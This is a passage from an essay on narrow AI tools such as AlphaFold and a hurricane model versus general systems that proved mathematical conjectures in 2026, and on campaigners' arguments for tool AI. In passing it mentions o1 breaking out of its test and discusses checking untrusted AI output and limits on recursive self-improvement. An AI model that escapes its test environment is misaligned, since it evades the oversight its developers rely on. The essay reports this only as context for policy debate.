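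DeepMind proved the case of the prime 5 with Cogentic, which coordinates several AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system made the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. Cogentic doesn't always seem to need such guidance. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers by Cogentic, including one on factoring whole numbers, and Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports that people contributed nothing to them after the first prompt.

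### A narrow model for hurricanes

Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. Like AlphaFold, the model does one task, predicting where a storm will go and how strong it will become. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks this one among its best tools.

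Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. In one respect this is a stronger result than AlphaFold's win over other modellers at CASP14, because this narrow model outperformed professional forecasters who could consult every available model, presumably including this one.

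The comparison is also a little uncomfortable for campaigners, who like tools because people stay in charge of them. If the forecasters saw the model's output and still published worse paths, their changes made the forecast less accurate on average. Gwern observed the same thing in chess, where human partners eventually lost games that the program would have won. That doesn't mean the center should let the model publish its own forecasts, because someone has to decide what to tell a city at the edge of the predicted path, and a mistake there does more harm than a few kilometres of error. But people no longer predict the path better, so their reason for staying in charge is that they are responsible for the warning.

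### Which problems suit a narrow model

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the company's test for choosing problems in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). A suitable problem involves a search through a huge number of possibilities, a clear objective, and either enough data to learn what the good possibilities look like or a simulator that can produce more. Protein structure prediction passes, since an average protein could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, and the roughly 150,000 known structures were "just about enough data". Hassabis thinks many problems pass, including weather, fusion, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

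Mathematics is the exception on that list, because the year's famous proofs came from general-purpose systems. Hassabis's conditions are a good way to identify problems that AI can solve, but not to judge whether a narrow model will be enough. That depends partly on whether the same question comes up many times. DeepMind could train AlphaFold because laboratories had already determined a protein chain's shape about 150,000 times. Forecasters have asked where a storm will go for every storm on record. The Riemann hypothesis is a single question that nobody had ever answered. A developer training a system to answer it would have to use the rest of mathematics as training material and would end up with a fairly general system. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

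AlphaFold also had a score that could guide each adjustment during training, because its error was a distance that shrank a little whenever the network improved. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so a solver that is halfway there has to judge for itself whether it is getting closer. That takes something like a mathematician's broad sense of what is promising.

The successes all had a reliable way to check the answer. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in its own file, used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. One expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only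 reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Checking a new protein structure is much slower and more expensive, but by 2020 other people had already paid for the measurements that DeepMind needed.

| Problem | Has anyone answered the same question many times? | How fast is a check? | What solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of a protein | Yes, about 150,000 times | Immediate, where a measurement exists | AlphaFold 2, a narrow model |
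| The path of a hurricane | Yes, for every recorded storm | A few days | Google DeepMind's hurricane model, also narrow |
| Unique Games Conjecture | No | Very fast in Lean | An OpenAI model, probably with little steering |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | About a day in Lean | Claude, with Alpöge steering |
| Cohen–Lenstra for the prime 5 | Once, for the prime 3 | Very fast in Lean | Gemini agents, with Pagano steering |
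| Which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease | A few times, mostly with failed drugs | Many years | Nothing yet |

The table counts against the coverage claim if campaigners mean only narrow models, because some valuable questions come up only once and general systems are now very good at those whose answers can be checked quickly. But the last row is the kind of question patients care about, and the year's proofs are little evidence about it, because an agent can't test thousands of Alzheimer's drugs a day the way it tries ideas for a proof. Gary Marcus made a similar point after OpenAI's August results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he applauded the model but warned that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, while cancer research offers neither.

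Once a company has paid to train a general system, it can try new problems for very little, in mathematics and well beyond it. A team that wants a narrow model for a new problem has to repeat much of the work that went into AlphaFold. OpenAI put the cost of the text its model generated in the successful August attempts at roughly $2,000, which leaves out the failed attempts and the enormous cost of training the model. Eric Drexler's collection of narrow services would have had to grow one expensive project at a time.

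### Did the proofs need an agent?

Campaigners who accept general-purpose assistants as tools can answer that the proofs required a general system, which they would allow, but not an autonomous one. The evidence for this is fairly good. According to eWeek, Alpöge said that Claude Fable, a publicly available model, reproduced roughly half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours. It had a generic prompt, no internet connection and full autonomy, meaning that nobody intervened.

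Fable was autonomous in that it decided for itself what to try next for up to a day, but it couldn't send an email, buy computing time or affect anything outside the machine it ran on. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy concerns long or complex tasks in the real world, and a proof search on a disconnected computer is long and complex but hardly in the real world. So none of these results seems to have required the kind of autonomy that frightens people most. They did require a system that divides up the work and keeps pursuing a goal, and Nate Soares of MIRI worried about this persistence when o1 broke out of its test.

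The strictest version of the question is whether a system with no goals, such as the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio's team proposes, could have found the proofs, and nobody has tried this. A person might reach a proof by asking such a system for the next step thousands of times, but somebody would soon automate the questions, and according to Soares's "three lines of code" argument, the result would be an agent.

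A person had some control over the Riemann proof by choosing the approach, but Alpöge describes being left behind near the end, and Torres notes that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. In 2012 Karnofsky imagined a tool whose user could inspect its reasoning, but nobody will inspect 250,000 pages. People can still trust the result because a simple program checked every line.

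This supports Tegmark's 2024 proposal that people should let an untrusted AI write their software and check only its proof that the software is correct. Alpöge has now shown that volunteers can check 17 million lines of machine-written proof in a day, so the approach can work at a scale where it was fair to doubt it. However, Lean's users already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted carefully. No such statement exists for "this assistant will not deceive its user", and writing one may be harder than proving it. The proofs would also still have to come from a leading general model like Claude, which MIRI's ceiling on training or PauseAI's pause would almost certainly have prevented anybody from building.

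The public would have lost very little so far under such a halt, at least directly. Aaronson's list of the October results includes a way to multiply whole numbers that beats a barrier from the 1960s, but the improvement is too slight to speed up any real computer. Most of the other results matter mainly to mathematicians and computer scientists. Nobody would die if a question about class groups, open since 1984, stayed open for another twenty years. In mathematics, the year therefore damaged the coverage claim much more than the cost claim.

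In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. Protein structure prediction suited AlphaFold because its predictions were easy to test. If Yudkowsky is right, general systems will become strong at many of the problems where narrow tools have done best. Narrow models would keep an advantage mainly on problems such as predicting protein structures and the weather, where the answer depends on a large body of measurements that reasoning cannot replace.

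### AlphaFold and its makers

Biologists still use AlphaFold heavily. John Jumper, who led its development, described an example in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). Biologists had found that cells stop breaking down certain proteins when a little-studied human protein called midnolin is missing, but they didn't know how midnolin recognised the proteins it helps to destroy. They ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with each of about 500 proteins that had responded to its loss. In about 40% of the predictions, two parts of midnolin clamped onto a short piece of the other protein. The biologists then cut that piece out of about ten of the proteins, and nine survived, as predicted. Another survived only partly. AlphaFold had predicted two places where midnolin could grip it, and once the biologists removed both, midnolin no longer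 destroyed it.

AlphaFold contributed to the middle of this study, after people had discovered that midnolin mattered and before they altered the proteins and grew the cells. A general agent could now run the 500 predictions and notice the clamp, and researchers already have coding agents operate other biological design tools, as the NTI report from the spring described. Such an agent competes with the biologist who runs AlphaFold, but it still needs AlphaFold for the same reason the biologist did. AlphaFold's competitors are other specialised models. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* reports that IsoDDE, a drug-design system from Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, scores 50% on the hardest tests of how drug molecules attach to proteins, against 23% for AlphaFold 3. For this kind of question, the campaigners' preference for specialised models still looks right.

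AlphaFold's makers have mixed feelings about tools versus general AI. Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying that, if he had had his way, DeepMind would have left its general AI "in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold", and that this might have cured cancer. Hassabis would have liked researchers to approach artificial general intelligence slowly and together, as physicists do at CERN, even if that took one or two decades longer. That delay is about as long as the one Tegmark wants, but Hassabis would have spent it building general AI carefully. He now runs one of the companies in the race. Jumper calls AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computation always beat designs that use expert knowledge. In June 2026 Tim Scarfe, who hosts Machine Learning Street Talk, said that Jumper had announced he was leaving Google for Anthropic,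 whose main product is a general model. Scarfe could only guess what Anthropic wanted from Jumper.

Dubach argues that AlphaFold's successors don't need money from chatbots, noting that AlphaFold 2's final training run would cost less than $1 million at public prices. He thinks researchers are the scarce resource, and that the commercial race has put most of them to work on language models. If he is right, a halt to general AI could speed up narrow science by freeing those researchers, but only if somebody paid them to do it. Alphabet's search advertising paid for AlphaFold, and nobody knows how much of that money would stay in research if the company stopped expecting to build general AI.

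### How campaigners argue now

The campaign's texts changed emphasis during 2026. The Future of Life Institute introduces the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a choice between AI that replaces people in more and more roles and trustworthy AI that amplifies what they can do. Aguirre discussed his essay series *A Better Path for AI* in May in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), an episode of the institute's podcast. The episode notes describe races to capture people's attention and emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence, all of which can concentrate power. Aguirre's alternative is "purpose-built" AI tools under meaningful human control, along with liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI itself and international cooperation. The notes do not mention AlphaFold.

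AlphaFold is a better example for this argument than for the one it was used to support in 2025, that tools would bring most of the benefits of superintelligence. The argument now needs only an example of a very capable AI that leaves people with work to do, and laboratories kept solving protein structures at almost the same rate after DeepMind released its predictions. The hurricane center still employs its forecasters. Mathematics looks much less reassuring. Aaronson's nine-year-old son teased Moshkovitz that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career, and Aaronson admitted that his son wasn't wrong.

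Mathematicians have begun their own dispute over whether AI is a tool or a replacement. Since June, thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which holds that credit and responsibility for a proof belong to people and should not be given to automated systems. But Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has listed no human authors on its results since May, and Anthropic has named Claude as an author. If a company thinks no person wrote a proof, it is hard to call the system that wrote it a tool, even though the system never acted outside a computer.

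"Purpose-built" is the weakest part of Aguirre's new formula. It describes AlphaFold, but OpenAI's model was not purpose-built for mathematics and it solved problems that purpose-built systems had not. Aguirre could reply that mathematicians were doing well without it, much as he wrote in 2025 that physics already has its nuclear physicists. This is a good reply for questions that can wait, but a weaker one for medicine if general systems ever become as useful there as they now are in mathematics.

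In the autumn the institute spoke more about losing control of AI than about its benefits. In September its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Tegmark's appearance on the podcast in November was about rogue swarms of AI bots. A limit on self-improvement would not affect AlphaFold, because predicting a protein's shape can't make the next AlphaFold more capable.

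A rule that halts superintelligence but allows tool AI would be harder to apply to AlphaEvolve than to AlphaFold, though Dubach includes both among the scientific successes of Hassabis's teams. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes to computer programs, and automatic tests to keep the changes that work. It can search for a better algorithm in almost any field where a computer can score the result. It has also made part of Gemini 23% faster and saved Google 0.7% of its total computing capacity. An inspector who looked only at the program could not tell whether it was a scientific tool or a way of building more powerful AI, because that depends on which code somebody gives it to improve.
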